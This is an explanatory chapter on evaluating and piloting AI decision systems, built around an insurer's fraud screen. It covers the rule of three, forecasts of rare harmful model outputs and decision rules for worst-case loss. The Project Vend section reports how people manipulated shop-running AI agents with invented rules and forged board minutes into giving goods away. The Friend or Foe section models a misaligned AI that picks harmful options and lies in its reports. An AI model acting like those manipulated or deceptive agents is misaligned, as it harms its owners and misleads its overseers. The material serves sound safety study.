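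Assigning policies at random separates their effect from outside events, but the unit of assignment matters. Suppose the insurer randomly assigns half of its claims to a group it never checks and the rest to a group it always checks. Fraudsters can't tell which group a claim will join, so they face a 50% chance of a check and the opportunists stay away. Per 1,000 claims, the unchecked group loses 20,000 and the checked group loses 60,000. Checking nothing looks better, as it did in the backtest, because fraudsters in the experiment never respond to an insurer that checks nothing.

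Assigning whole regions would reveal the difference, provided that people in each region learn how their own claims are handled. This would be expensive, because the region without checks would lose 500,000 per 1,000 claims. An insurer may also have too few regions to average out their other differences, and fraudsters can file claims in a region where they don't live.

Simulated counterparties avoid those drawbacks. A company can let them adapt for thousands of rounds, repeat the test for each new policy and try policies that would be too dangerous in practice. But the results depend on assumptions about how people will respond, which is what the company is trying to learn. If the insurer assumes that opportunists give up once it checks 30% of claims, the simulation will predict a loss of 32,000 for that policy. If they don't give up until it checks 50%, the insurer will lose 368,000 under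 the same policy.

Using language models to play the counterparties doesn't remove this problem. Cao and colleagues cite research in which no language model faithfully reproduced the decisions of individual investors. Simulated markets have the same weakness. Xu and colleagues say the price responses in these markets need to be calibrated against real trades of a similar size.

A simulation can still help if the company tests a range of values for the uncertain assumption instead of guessing one. Suppose the insurer is confident that opportunists give up once it checks somewhere between 30% and 70% of claims. Checking 70% then loses 48,000 a month wherever in that range the true figure lies. That is 12,000 less than checking every claim would lose and, if the true figure is 50%, only 8,000 more than the best policy would lose. The insurer could start at 70% and gradually lower the share in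 one region, watching for when fraud begins to rise.

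## What a pilot can and cannot show

Lowering the share of checks in one region first is an example of a pilot, or limited live deployment. A pilot can reveal problems that an offline test misses, because real customers do things no tester thought of, and busy adjusters may ignore the system's warnings or trust them too much. Mistakes in a pilot also cost real money, so somebody has a reason to notice them.

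But a pilot is small and often unrepresentative. Some failures are too rare to appear in it, some attackers won't target it, and some effects arise only when the system is fully deployed.

### The rule of three

Suppose the insurer lets a new system settle 300 claims and finds no serious errors. If each claim has the same chance p of a serious error and the claims are independent, the chance of a clean record over n claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the error rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

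(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 300 clean claims put an upper bound of 1% on the serious error rate. A system with that rate would make about 1,000 serious errors in 100,000 claims. The true rate may be far lower, but the pilot can't rule out 1%. To bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000, the insurer would need 300,000 clean claims.

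A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 claims. The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, a pilot with no recorded errors gives a bound of 6/n.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. At the time, about 1.1 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the same rate means 8.7 billion miles, or 400 years for those hundred cars.

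Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries from self-driving cars, because it would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. In Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self driving cars*, Paddock says that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. Cars ten times as deadly as human drivers would still have a one-in-three chance of covering that distance without a death.

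This reasoning treats the test miles as the only evidence. The mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that engineers take precautions when they build a car, so test miles add to confidence they already have. Suppose the insurer's engineers think there is a 90% chance that their system's error rate is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. After 300 clean claims, the chance of the higher rate falls from 10% to about 0.5%. If they had started at 50%, it would fall only to about 5%. The same pilot can therefore justify different levels of confidence, so the insurer needs good grounds for its starting estimate. The post adds that strong safety claims remain hard to prove even with this approach.

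### Forecasting failures from near misses

A small test reveals more if testers measure how close each case came to failing. A language model's answers vary, so a request that it handles safely once may produce a harmful answer one time in 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests grows in a fairly regular way as the set gets larger:

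−log p(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

Here p(n) is the elicitation probability exceeded by only one request in n. Testers estimate the constants C and k from the ten riskiest requests in their test.

For example, suppose the insurer tests its claims agent on 1,000 letters, running each letter many times. The riskiest 1% of letters produce an improper payment at least once in 10,000 runs, and the riskiest 0.1% at least once in 1,000. The exponent of ten has gone from 4 to 3, a fall of a quarter. If it falls by a quarter with every tenfold increase in letters, the forecast is:

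| Number of letters | Chance of an improper payment from the riskiest letter |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 50 |

An error that is unlikely in any one case can be likely across many. If each of 100,000 letters had a 1-in-50,000 chance of an improper payment, there would be an 86% chance of at least one.

The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for help with making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, and 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest, missed by an average factor of about 250. Underestimates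 give a company false confidence, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

Most of these forecasts concerned one specific harmful answer, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

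Jones and colleagues assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that attackers don't adapt. They checked forecasts only for deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test. They expect the pattern to hold well beyond that, but a forecast for a billion requests is hard to check. Only ten requests determine the forecast, so an unlucky sample can shift it a lot.

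A tester could instead search for requests that make the system fail. Jones and colleagues reply that such a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones if the tester looks in the wrong place. The two methods have different weaknesses, so using both seems sensible.

Measuring very small probabilities by plain repetition takes many samples, and newer research tries to reduce the number needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes steering a model towards harmful answers so that they appear often, then giving each one less weight to correct for the steering. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another sampling method, whose estimates could be used as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

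### Attackers who wait for the launch

The assumption that later cases will resemble the pilot's fails most badly with fraud. Suppose finding a way to trick the insurer's system costs 50,000 in time and failed attempts, and each use of the trick yields 20. An attacker breaks even after 50,000 ÷ 20 = 2,500 uses. In a pilot of 1,000 decisions, an attacker behind every one would gain only 20,000, so nobody seeking a profit would try. Once the system makes 100,000 decisions a month, an attacker behind 2.5% of them recovers the cost in a month.

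The rule of three can't be relied on here because it assumes that the pilot's cases are a fair sample of later ones. Someone who finds the trick during the pilot also has a reason to keep it secret until the launch, since using it early would earn little and might lead the insurer to fix the flaw.

Better tools can lower the break-even point. If they cut the cost of the search to 10,000, an attacker needs only 500 uses to recover it, and even the pilot is worth attacking. The insurer can make a search unprofitable by blocking new tricks quickly. If it always blocks them within 1,000 uses, a search that costs 50,000 loses money however large the system gets. A pilot can test how quickly staff detect a trick even if no real attacker turns up, because the insurer can plant a few improper claims and time the response.

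### Project Vend

A pilot can attract plenty of people who attack the system for fun. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how an AI agent ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service, while people from the start-up Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

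The shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also made mistakes when no one was trying to manipulate it. According to Anthropic, the agent passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that costs $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines run by AI agents at AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. On most days, people tried several times to trick each agent. None of the agents made a meaningful profit. One sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. Well-meaning customers could help get an agent back on track by reminding it that it was supposed to make a profit.

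In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase with newer models, better tools and another agent acting as chief executive. Weeks with a loss became rare. The agent reliably served customers who acted in good faith, finding what they wanted and charging enough to make a profit. But staff who tried to exploit it still could. One nearly got it to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a future date, which American law bans.

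The agent's profits improved partly because Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing it for discounts. A company that looked only at the profit figures could have overestimated the agent's resistance to attack.

Anthropic then handed the agent to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. In an account republished by To Vima, the reporter Joanna Stern says the first version followed its rules while a handful of colleagues were in the chat. Then she let in nearly 70 journalists. One spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, and another cited an invented company rule to make it stop charging. The agent also bought a PlayStation 5 and gave it away, and the shop ended more than $1,000 in the red.

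The second version, with a newer model and the chief-executive agent, kept charging for a while. Then a reporter produced forged board minutes that suspended all for-profit sales. Both agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

The small number of users helps to explain why the early days went well. If each user has a 3% chance of being both able and willing to break the agent, the chance of having at least one such person is 14% among five users and 88% among 70. A trouble-free trial with a few friendly colleagues is therefore weak evidence about a larger group.

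Andon Labs accepts that testing in these offices, among people who enjoy tricking AI systems, may be less realistic. The journalists risked nothing by forging a document, whereas a customer of an ordinary shop might be prosecuted. The contents of an office fridge are also worth too little to attract professional fraudsters, so the project reveals little about them.

The models in these trials date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Andon Labs has since moved on to a street-front shop in San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company's founders gave a Claude-based agent $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to manage. Trials there will probably involve more ordinary shoppers than trials in an AI company's lunchroom.

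### Effects that change with scale

In 2025 Andon Labs could monitor almost every conversation with customers by hand because it had only seven machines. Pilots often get closer attention than anyone could give a full-scale deployment.

In *The Voltage Effect* (2022), the economist John List explains why ideas that work in a trial often disappoint when everybody adopts them. The first result may have been luck, or the people in the trial may have been unusual. The idea may also depend on something scarce, such as an exceptional teacher, or have side effects on people outside the trial. One of List's examples is a smart thermostat that its engineers expected to save energy, but that didn't in ordinary homes, where people overrode its settings.

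Volunteers can distort a pilot in the same way. Suppose 20% of an insurer's adjusters are keen to try a new system, and it saves each of them two hours a week. The other 80% dislike it and each lose half an hour a week working around it. A pilot with volunteers will show a saving of two hours a week per person, but the average saving across all the adjusters is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0 hours.

Interference between cases is harder to spot. A chain with two shops, each with 1,000 customers a week, tries an automated pricing system in one of them. The system cuts prices and attracts 100 more customers, 80 of whom used to go to the other shop. The pilot shop now has 1,100 customers and the other has 920, so comparing the two shops gives an apparent gain of 180 customers, although the chain has gained only 20. If both shops adopt the system, neither can take customers from the other. Comparing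 separate towns, where customers can't easily switch shops, would give a better estimate.

Full deployment also replaces many different human errors with one system's errors. Suppose an insurer has 100 branches, each with a 1% chance per year of a disaster that costs 50,000. If the disasters are independent, the insurer loses 50,000 in an average year, and the chance of ten or more disasters in one year is less than one in a million. If a single system runs every branch and has a 1% chance per year of a fault that hits them all, the average loss is still 50,000, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of losing 5 million in one year. A pilot in one branch can't distinguish these cases, because that branch has the same 1% chance of a disaster in both.

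Using several agents doesn't necessarily spread this risk. Anthropic warned after the first phase of Project Vend that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. In the second phase, the chief-executive agent ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

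### The Epic sepsis model

A medical alarm shows how much results can depend on the site. Epic, a medical-records software company, developed a model to warn hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system.

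The main measure was the AUC, the chance that the model gives a random hospital stay with sepsis a higher score than a random stay without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's documents and other data Epic had helped to publish gave AUCs from 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan the AUC was 0.63.

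The alarm was also of little practical use. Wong and colleagues found that it went off in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, only one for every 38 stays with an alert. Staff who get that many alerts may start to ignore them, and the AUC doesn't measure this effect.

Part of the gap came from how Epic labeled sepsis cases. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the team considered imprecise. The mix of patients also mattered. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reports worse results at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

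*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the sepsis model. A hospital group that ran its pilot at the site with the best result would not have learned how poorly the model performed at the worst. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* also found that outside results for several of Epic's tools were lower and more variable than the company's own.

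Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, whereas the second learns from each hospital's data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 stays at four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This was a big improvement, but results still varied between institutions and false alarms were still common. The researchers recommend that every institution run its own test.

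### Getting more from a pilot

Expanding in stages can limit the damage from undetected faults. After n clean decisions, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3/n. At that upper bound, a stage that doubles the total number of decisions adds n more and would produce about three failures on average. A stage that multiplies the total by ten adds 9n and would produce about 27. At 5,000 per failure, the company would lose about 15,000 in the first case and 135,000 in the second. Starting from 300 decisions, passing 100,000 takes nine doublings but only three tenfold stages.

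This calculation assumes that the failure rate stays the same as the system grows, so each stage should also test something new. The insurer could add a branch that didn't volunteer, or stop giving the pilot extra support.

Paid attackers can stand in for the fraudsters who would otherwise wait for the launch. Their pay has to reflect what an attack would be worth at full scale. If a search costs 50,000 and has an even chance of finding a trick, a reward paid only for success has to exceed 100,000 before a professional will take the job. That reward is worth paying if the trick could cost the insurer 2 million, but not if it could cost 60,000. The insurer can lower the price by showing the attackers how the system works. It should report their success rate separately from the pilot's failure rate, because the attackers aren't a sample of its customers.

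The insurer also needs stopping rules, set in advance, that halt the expansion after, for example, the third improper payment or any single loss above 20,000. These rules work only if the insurer discovers errors quickly. If it takes 60 days to discover an improper payment and the system makes 1,000 decisions a day, the system will have made 60,000 more decisions before anyone knows about the first mistake. Each stage should therefore last longer than the usual delay in discovering errors.

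The rules should also fix what counts as a successful pilot. Suppose the true error rate is 1%. A pilot of 300 decisions has only a 5% chance of being error-free, but a manager who dismisses every failed pilot as bad luck and starts again has about an even chance of getting an error-free one within 14 attempts. Extending a pilot after a failure also raises the chance of passing, though by less. With one error, the upper bound on the error rate falls back to 1% after 474 decisions in total. But if the insurer accepts either 300 error-free decisions or one error in 474, a system with a 1% error rate has a 7.5% chance of passing, not 5%. A company that wants the option to extend should allow for this before the pilot starts.

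If the insurer repairs the system after a failure, the earlier failure-free decisions are still some evidence that the repaired system is reliable, as long as the repair was small, but the rule of three doesn't measure how much.

A stopping rule can take effect before a failure occurs. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability during deployment and using it to forecast how much longer the system can run at low risk. An insurer could rerun each week's letters in a copy of the system that can't make payments, and pause the expansion if the riskiest letters were getting close to triggering a payment. New letters would update the forecast, although a new kind of fraud could still succeed before the next update.

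## Combining average and worst-case results in a decision to deploy

By the end of a pilot, an insurer may have a good average for one system and a good worst case for another. The three claims screens compared earlier show the problem. Losses are in thousands per week, and the last column assumes that fraud rings attack in 2% of weeks:

| System | Ordinary week | Attacked week | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
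| A | 2 | 60 | 3.16 |
| B | 5 | 20 | 5.30 |
| C | 12 | 15 | 12.06 |

A has the lowest expected loss, and C has the lowest worst-case loss. The insurer can install only one, so it needs a rule for combining the two figures.

### A weighted sum

The simplest rule gives the worst case a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − w) × expected loss + w × worst-case loss

With a weight of 10%, A scores 8.8, B 6.8 and C 12.4, so the insurer picks B. It would pick A if the weight were below about 5%, and C if it were above about 57%.

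When there are only two conditions, attack and no attack, adding weight to the worst case is the same as calculating the expected loss with a higher probability of attack. A weight of 10% raises a 2% weekly chance of attack to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 11.8%. Managers who find that weight reasonable should therefore ask whether they would also plan for an attack every eight or nine weeks.

A weighted sum makes sense if the insurer's only concern is that its estimate of 2% may be wrong. It works less well if the insurer is worried about ruin, because it trades expected loss against worst-case loss at the same rate however large the worst case is. With a 10% weight on the worst case, reducing expected loss by 1 offsets an increase of 9 in worst-case loss, even if that increase would bankrupt the company.

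### A limit on the worst case

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a rule that avoids this. They limit the worst-case loss to the minimax loss, here 15, plus a stated amount. Among the options within that limit, they choose the one with the lowest average loss, using probabilities guessed from past experience.

| Limit | Allowance above 15 | Systems within the limit | Choice | Expected loss |
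|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 | A, B, C | A | 3.16 |
| 25 | 10 | B, C | B | 5.30 |
| 15 | 0 | C | C | 12.06 |

B is the choice under any limit from 20 to just under 60, so the managers don't have to settle whether 25 or 40 is right. The guess about how often rings attack also matters less. With a limit of 25, B remains the choice unless rings attack in more than 58% of weeks. With a limit of 60, A is the choice only if they attack in fewer than 7% of weeks.

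In the table, tightening the limit from 60 to 25 costs 2.14 a week, or about 111 a year, and reduces the loss in an attacked week by 40. Tightening it again to 15 costs another 352 a year but reduces that loss by only 5 more.

The limit should be based on facts outside the test, such as how much the insurer can afford to lose and how long it might take to notice an attack. If it can spare 500 and might take 20 weeks to notice, the limit is 25 a week. A strict limit has the drawback of ruling out a system with a worst-case loss of 25.1, however much that system saves. The measured worst case also has a margin of error. If a test puts the loss at 24, give or take 3, the true loss could be above 25, so it is safer to compare the upper end of the range, 27, with the limit.

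### Separate pass marks

A company can also set a pass mark for each measure. Suppose the insurer wants an expected loss of at most 6 and a worst-case loss of at most 25. Only B passes. If the insurer lowers the first mark to 4, no system passes, and if it raises the marks to 15 and 60, they all do. Pass marks show which systems are acceptable, but when several pass, the insurer still needs a way to choose among them. If it chooses the one with the lowest expected loss, it is using Hodges and Lehmann's rule with extra limits.

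Pass marks are most useful for results that have no common unit, such as money lost and customers' data exposed. But each extra pass mark makes it more likely that a good system will be rejected by chance. If a good system has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one.

The insurer should judge its present arrangements by the same thresholds. If its adjusters lose 8 in an ordinary week and 30 in a week with an attack, they fail both tests, so keeping them isn't a safe option.

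### When the choice of system changes the chance of attack

So far, the probability of attack has been 2% whichever system the insurer installs. It is unlikely to be the same for every system if the attackers want money, because they will prefer one that pays them well.

Suppose an attack costs a ring 30 a week, always succeeds and yields whatever the system loses. Attacking A yields 60, a profit of 30, while attacking B loses the ring 10 and attacking C loses it 15. Rings will therefore attack A every week and leave the others alone. The insurer's weekly loss is then 60 with A, 5 with B and 12 with C, so B is the best choice, even though A had the lowest expected loss when the probability was fixed at 2%.

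The answer depends heavily on the cost of an attack:

| Weekly cost of an attack | Systems worth attacking | Loss with A | Loss with B | Loss with C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60 | None | 2 | 5 | 12 | A |
| 20 to 60 | A | 60 | 5 | 12 | B |
| 15 to 20 | A and B | 60 | 20 | 12 | C |
| Below 15 | All | 60 | 20 | 15 | C |

The argument for B rests on several premises:

- *Attackers want a profit.* A saboteur or a prankster may attack B at a loss. If such people attack in a share q of weeks, B loses 5 + 15q and C loses 12 + 3q, so B is still better than C unless q exceeds 58%.
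- *They know which system pays.* If rings haven't discovered A's weakness, A may do well for a while. But it beats an unattacked B only if rings attack it in fewer than about 5% of weeks.
- *The attack works and the attacker collects the loss.* If attacks on A succeed less than half the time, or more than half of A's loss goes on lawyers and investigators, a ring expects to make less than 30 and A is safe from it.
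- *The cost recurs every week.* If 30 buys a trick that works for longer, B is worth attacking as soon as the trick lasts two weeks.

Expected loss can still be the right measure if the insurer estimates the probability of attack separately for each system. The insurer can also use the cost of an attack to set its limit, since a profit-seeking ring has no reason to attack a system that pays out less than the attack costs. If an attack costs 30, a limit just below 30 selects B. Against saboteurs, the insurer has to base the limit on what it can afford to lose.

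### Delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

The AI system may also work against its owner. In *Friend or Foe*, the economists Fudenberg and Liang (2026, revising a 2025 version) ask how much discretion to give an AI whose goals may match the owner's or be the exact opposite.

In the model, a designer must decide who gets a treatment that helps some people and harms others. Treating someone who benefits scores 1, treating someone who doesn't scores −1, and not treating scores 0. The designer knows what share of each group would benefit, such as 4/9 of patients aged 18 to 39, but not which people. The AI may be able to identify them using other data. The designer fixes how many people in each group to treat, and the AI chooses which ones.

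Suppose 400 of 900 patients would benefit from treatment. Treating everyone would score 400 − 500 = −100, so without the AI the designer treats nobody and scores 0. If the designer instead lets the AI choose 400 people using unrestricted data, the score depends on whether the AI is aligned. In the best case, the data identify everyone who would benefit and the AI is aligned, so the score is 400. In the worst case, the data are just as good but the AI picks 400 people who won't benefit, so the score is −400.

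Every option the designer has gives a pair of scores, one for the best case and one for the worst. Fudenberg and Liang call the pairs that no other option can beat on both counts the risk-reward frontier. With unrestricted data, this frontier is a straight line on which every gain in the best case costs an equal loss in the worst case. For a share p that would benefit, the scores per person are:

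| | p up to 1/2 | p above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 0 | 2p − 1 |
| Best case with the AI | p | p |
| Worst case with the AI | −p | 3p − 2 |

The AI can add or subtract p in the left-hand column and 1 − p in the right-hand column. Letting it choose fewer people reduces the possible gain and the possible loss in proportion. If the designer combines the two cases in a weighted sum, an AI with unrestricted data is therefore worth using only if the worst case has a weight below one half.

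The equal trade also requires a mistake to do as much harm as a correct treatment does good. In the first version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) note that the rate of exchange follows the ratio of that harm to that good, at least for groups in which fewer than a third or more than two-thirds would benefit. If the harm is ten times the good, each point of possible gain puts ten points at risk.

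Restricting the AI's data can improve the trade-off between the best and worst cases. Suppose the designer gives the AI only data that can never be used to single out a group of patients in which less than a third would benefit, and lets it choose 150 of the 900. In the best case, all 150 benefit and the score is 150. In the worst case, only 50 benefit and the score is 50 − 100 = −50. The designer now risks losing 50 points for a chance to gain 150. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case and 3/8 on the best, this option scores 25, compared with −100 for unrestricted data and 0 for not using the AI.

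The restriction works because the data can still show an aligned AI who would certainly benefit, without showing a misaligned AI who would certainly be harmed, which it could exploit. In groups where most people would benefit, the designer should reverse the restriction, because the AI's task there is to find the few people to leave out.

The designer should rely on the AI most in groups where the known odds are close to even. In the researchers' example, 4/9 of the youngest patients would benefit, and by the researchers' formulas the AI is worth using for them as long as the weight on the worst case is below 90%. The limit is about 71% for the middle group, where 7/10 would benefit, and about 56% for the oldest, where 1/10 would. A designer who puts more weight on the worst case would therefore stop using the AI for the oldest patients first.

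The 2025 version had no cap on the number of treatments. The AI reported how the data related to the benefits, and the designer treated anyone whose reported chance of benefiting was at least one half. In one example, 40% of people would benefit, and the data split everyone into groups of 40% and 60%. In the worst case, none of the larger group would benefit, but a misaligned AI reports that two-thirds of them would. This matches the known total of 40%, so the designer can't detect the lie and treats the whole group, scoring −0.6 per person. Capping treatments at 40% limits the loss to 0.4. Such a cap is practical because counting treatments is much easier than checking the reason for each one.

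Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge several simplifications. Their AI is wholly aligned or wholly misaligned, and the designer decides once, without learning from results. The worst case also combines a hostile AI with the facts most favorable to it. The designer also has to know how much the data could reveal, which is difficult in practice. A capable AI might infer a patient's condition from a field that looked harmless, making the protection weaker than it appeared.

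### Which should come first?

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that research on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe must limit the worst outcomes instead of improving the average. The main reasons are that the losses may be fat-tailed, meaning that rare losses are so large that they make up most of the total, and that an advanced system may hide its faults during a test.

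When losses have a fat tail, the average loss can keep rising as the number of cases grows. Suppose a system loses 10 in one case out of 10, 100 in one out of 100, 1,000 in one out of 1,000, and so on without end. Each size of loss adds 1 to the average. A test of 1,000 cases typically includes the first three sizes and shows an average loss of around 3. A million cases typically include six sizes and average around 6, so the test average does not predict the average loss in a larger deployment.

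Navaie proposes requiring stronger evidence the more severe and irreversible a failure could be. The model is aviation, where American guidance sets a design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through flying alone would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, so engineers also have to rely on the design itself, with backups and independent checks. Navaie uses aviation only as an analogy, because nobody has comparable failure data for advanced AI.

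Prioritizing the worst case also harms people. System C loses 7,000 more than B in an ordinary week. If all of that loss comes from delaying honest claims, at 100 each, C delays 70 more honest claimants than B does in such a week. The figure of 100 doesn't include the harm to a family waiting for a new roof. In the treatment example, a designer who never uses the AI avoids its worst case, but 400 patients go without something that would have helped them.

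Self-driving cars raise the same problem. At the American death rate in the RAND report, people driving 10 billion miles a year would cause about 110 deaths. If a fleet that was 20% safer could replace them, each year spent waiting for proof that it was safer would result in about 22 more deaths. If the fleet turned out to be more dangerous than human drivers, waiting would have saved lives.

Navaie would presume that any nonzero chance of catastrophe is unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise, but also accepts that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose system completely safe. Navaie doesn't propose applying this presumption to ordinary business decisions, where it could block every system indefinitely. It is more reasonable where a mistake could cause irreversible harm on a huge scale.

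How much weight an insurer should give the worst case depends mainly on whether it could survive the worst loss and whether an opponent can cause it. If the insurer could go bankrupt, or a fraud ring could repeat an attack at will, it should first rule out systems that exceed a limit on worst-case loss, then choose among the rest by average result. If losses are small, independent and recoverable, as with the post office's letters, a strict limit mostly makes customers pay for protection the company doesn't need. In both cases the insurer should count the burden its caution puts on other people, much of which won't appear in its own accounts.

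### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers both accuracy and resistance to attack, but only for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Whether an insurer's fraud screen is high-risk depends on its exact use.

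The text of the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers must:

- state the accuracy levels and the measures used in the instructions for use
- make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its dealings with people or other systems
- reduce the risk that a system which keeps learning will be misled by its own biased outputs
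- protect it against outsiders who try to alter its behaviour, with measures against tampered training data and deceptive inputs where appropriate.

The article sets no numerical pass mark and doesn't mention worst-case loss or tail averages. A provider could apparently meet the duty to declare accuracy by reporting only an average, but would still have to meet the separate requirements on robustness and security.

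These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets their start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and was to take effect three days later. Article 15 will generally cover a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

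Article 55 of the AI Act requires adversarial testing only from providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* explains that the act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold now under review. According to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these providers must evaluate their models with up-to-date methods and carry out and document adversarial tests. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks.

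The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives 2 August 2025 as the starting date for duties on general-purpose models, with special rules for models already on the market by then. The 2026 amendment doesn't change that date. An insurer that builds a claims agent on such a model can't rely on the provider's tests alone, because they won't cover the insurer's own filters, payment limits and claimants.

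### A model report

A buyer can ask for much more than the law requires. The example below is for system B, with invented results and money in thousands. Navaie's scoring system for research gives full marks only for practices that the evidence explicitly shows, and reviewers choose the lower score when in doubt. Readers of a test report can likewise treat a missing figure as a failed test.

| Figure to demand | Example |
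|---|---|
| Expected loss | 5.3 a week if rings attack in 2% of weeks (95% interval 4.6 to 6.0) |
| Alternatives | A 3.2, C 12.1, present adjusters 8.4 |
| Worst-case loss | 20 a week, at most 23 allowing for error; limit 25 |
| Conditions covered | Rings that submit up to 200 forged claims a week and can't see scores |
| Conditions left out | Insiders who leak the rules |
| Tail average | 15 over the worst 5% of weeks |
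| Attacker's cost and gain | A week of forged claims costs 30 and yields 20 |
| Adaptive attack | Attacker knew the filter and had 250 letters per scenario; no payment in 40 scenarios, but 31 with the filter off |
| Honest claims paid without delay | 95% normally, 93% during an attack |
| Lowest accuracy in any group | 91%, for 400 claims in Spanish; groups chosen in advance |
| Consistency | Same decision in all five runs for 97% of claims |
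| Selection | 20 versions tried; the winner tested once on 5,000 unused claims |
| Leakage | Scrambling later file entries changed no inputs; the check caught every planted note |
| Pilot | No serious errors in 300 claims, so a rate below 1% for similar claims |
| Cost to honest customers | 49 delays per 1,000 claims, averaging six days |
| Independent check | An outside team reran the strongest attack |
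| Stopping rule | Pause after the third improper payment or any single loss above 20 |
| When to retest | After any change to the model, prompt or tools |
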